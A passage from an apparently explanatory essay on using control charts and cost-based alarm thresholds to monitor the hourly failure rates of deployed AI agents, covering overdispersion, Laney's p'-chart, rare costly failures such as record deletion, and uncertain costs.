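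The share of alarms that are false matters more to an engineer than the probability of a false alarm. But when no agent has a fault, every alarm is false, and capping the average share at 10 per cent still allows alarms in one hourly check out of ten. Someone would then spend 2.4 hours a day looking for faults that do not exist. To match the economic limit for rare shifts, the company would have to set the cap at about 0.7 per cent.

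Each false alarm may also cost more when a central team watches other teams' agents. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* points out that false alarms about hospitals take up both the investigators' and the hospitals' time. The $300 should likewise include the time of both the central team and the team whose agent it investigates.

Some faults affect every agent, such as a bad update to a model they share. With 200 separate charts, one such fault could produce more than a hundred alarms in an hour. A chart of the combined failure rate covers 100,000 tasks an hour, so a three-point rise in that rate is a shift of 48 sigmas. But if only one agent's failure rate rises by three points, the combined rate rises by just a quarter of a sigma. The company therefore needs the combined chart to detect shared faults and the separate charts to detect local ones,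 and it should group alarms that arrive together before anyone investigates.

### More variation than the binomial formula predicts

Real failure rates may vary more from hour to hour than the binomial sigma predicts. *GardenBench* (2026) tested models on the same tasks every day in the second half of August 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed close to their averages, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro fluctuated most. Chance explains some of this, but the difference between models is a reason to measure each agent's variation instead of assuming the binomial value.

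Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no lasting trend, but scores rose and fell in daily and weekly patterns. These patterns accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the ten-run averages and moved the score by about 14 points out of 100 from peak to trough. They suggest that the patterns arise because suppliers use methods that need less computation when servers are busy. The study covers one task and an older model, so the size of the swing may not apply to other agents.

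Even a small daily swing in the failure rate can cause false alarms. If the invented agent normally fails 5 per cent of tasks in the busiest hour, instead of the average 4 per cent, the chance of at least 35 failures in that hour is 3.0 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent in an average hour. It is better to set the centre line for each hour from the same hour in earlier weeks than to widen the limit all day, which would hide faults at quiet times.

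Other excess variation has no pattern that anyone can predict, and sigma then has to come from the observed data. The statistician David Laney proposed a widely used method, the p′-chart, which *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out in these steps:

1. Divide each point's distance from the centre line by its binomial sigma.
2. Find the average difference between one of these values and the next, ignoring the sign.
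3. Divide that average by 1.128, which converts it into a standard deviation.
4. Multiply the binomial sigma by the result.

If the variation is purely binomial, the result is close to one and the limits hardly change.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of hospital data that show how large the correction can be. In an average week, about 279,000 patients attended, and 4.7 per cent weren't seen within four hours. With so many patients, the binomial sigma is only 0.04 percentage points, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside three-sigma limits. Laney's method multiplies sigma by almost 11. This widens the limits to about 3.4 and 6.0 per cent, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

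The wider limits don't prove that all twenty weeks were alike. Some of the variation may have causes that the hospitals could have found and removed, and a sigma estimated from the data includes that variation as if it were ordinary. By Shewhart's economic definition of an assignable cause, the weekly variation belongs in sigma if finding its causes would cost more than it saved.

In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011), Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing English hospital organisations, and distinguished two corrections. The first multiplies the binomial sigma by a constant, which suits clustered failures. The second adds a separate variance for real differences in the underlying rate, and it usually fitted their data better. Before estimating the correction, they reduced the influence of extreme results by setting the highest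 and lowest tenth to cut-off values. A company whose records include past incidents needs a similar step.

The distinction matters when a company considers grading more tasks. Suppose the invented agent's true failure rate varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.98 points. Variances add, so sigma rises from 0.88 points to 1.3. Grading ten times as many tasks would shrink the binomial part to 0.28 points, but the total would still be 1.0 because grading more tasks doesn't reduce the variation in the true rate.

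With a sigma of 1.3 points, the three-point shift is only 2.3 sigmas, and the cheapest multiple falls from 3.1 to 2.7. The limit still rises from 35 failures to about 38 because sigma is larger. The cost is about $3.70 an hour. Keeping the limits at three binomial sigmas would cause a false alarm about every other day and cost the company about $8.30 an hour.

Some teams test for excess variation before deciding which chart to use. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a study of hospital prescribing, compared the observed variation with the binomial prediction and chose Laney's chart because the difference was statistically significant. Spiegelhalter and colleagues advise against such preliminary tests in general. For a chart with a long record, using the observed sigma from the start seems simpler because, as Laney notes, his limits match the ordinary ones when the data are binomial. According to *The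 I′-chart*, the difference is usually negligible for low counts.

The observed variation can also be smaller than the binomial formula predicts if the company reruns the same 500 test tasks every hour. Suppose 15 of them always fail and each of the others fails about 1 per cent of the time. The average is still 20 failures, but the standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 4.4, so binomial limits would be twice as far from the average as intended.

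### Failures that need no rate limit

Some failures are so costly that a single one justifies searching for the cause. Suppose the hypothetical agent wrongly deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100,000, or about once every 200 hours, and each deletion costs $50,000. A fault begins once every 336 hours and raises the rate to one task in 1,000, or one deletion every two hours.

Searching after every deletion costs $300 each time there is no fault, or about $1.50 an hour. If the company waited for a second deletion before searching, each fault would destroy one more customer's records, at an average cost of $149 an hour. By the same arithmetic, responding to the first event is cheaper for any failure that costs more than about $500.

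The hourly failure rate doesn't help detect a deletion, because one deletion raises it by only 0.2 percentage points, less than a quarter of a sigma. On a separate chart of deletions, the expected number is 0.005 an hour with a sigma of 0.07, so one deletion is about 14 sigmas above the centre line. Any t below that gives the same correct rule, which is to investigate every deletion.

If the agent deletes records several times a day when nothing has changed, it is steady but too dangerous for the job. The remedy is to redesign it, for example by requiring a person to approve every deletion.

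### When the costs are uncertain

Few companies know the cost of a failure to within a factor of two, and some may not know it to within a factor of ten. In the next table, the company guesses $20 and uses three-sigma limits, while the true cost is $2, $20 or $200.

| True cost of a failure | Cheapest threshold | Equivalent t | Lowest cost per hour | Cost per hour at three sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
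| $2 | 38 failures | 3.9 to 4.1 | $0.32 | $0.81 |
| $20 | 35 failures | 3.2 to 3.4 | $2.05 | $2.16 |
| $200 | 32 failures | 2.5 to 2.7 | $14.40 | $15.67 |

If the company's estimate of the cost of a failure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the cheapest threshold moves by three failures, or about 0.7 sigmas. If failures cost a tenth of the estimate, three-sigma limits cost two and a half times the minimum, but the excess is only 48 cents an hour. If failures cost ten times the estimate, the limits cost 9 per cent more than the minimum, an excess of $1.27 an hour.

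A company that considers all three values equally likely should use their average, $74 a failure, rather than the middle value, because the hourly cost rises in proportion to M. The cheapest threshold is then 33 failures, and three sigma costs less than 1 per cent more. Allowing for uncertainty about losses therefore gives a slightly narrower limit than the middle value would, and makes three sigma a good starting point here.

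Uncertainty about the cost of a search has the opposite effect. If F is equally likely to be $30, $300 or $3,000, its average is $1,110 and the cheapest threshold is 36 failures. Three-sigma limits would cost about 50% more than the minimum. A company that isn't sure what its engineers do after a false alarm should therefore either find out first or start with limits slightly wider than three sigma.

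The shift rate is the easiest input to estimate. At one shift every two weeks, the company would see about 13 real faults in half a year, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30 per cent. It can estimate F and M from the same alarms if someone records how long each search took, whether it found a cause, and how many tasks failed before the repair.

The company can also use these records to check its other assumptions. With three-sigma limits, the hypothetical deployment should have about twenty alarms in five months, and eleven or twelve of them should be real. If only three are real, then probably either shifts are rarer than the company assumed or its estimate of sigma is too small. In either case, the threshold should be higher.
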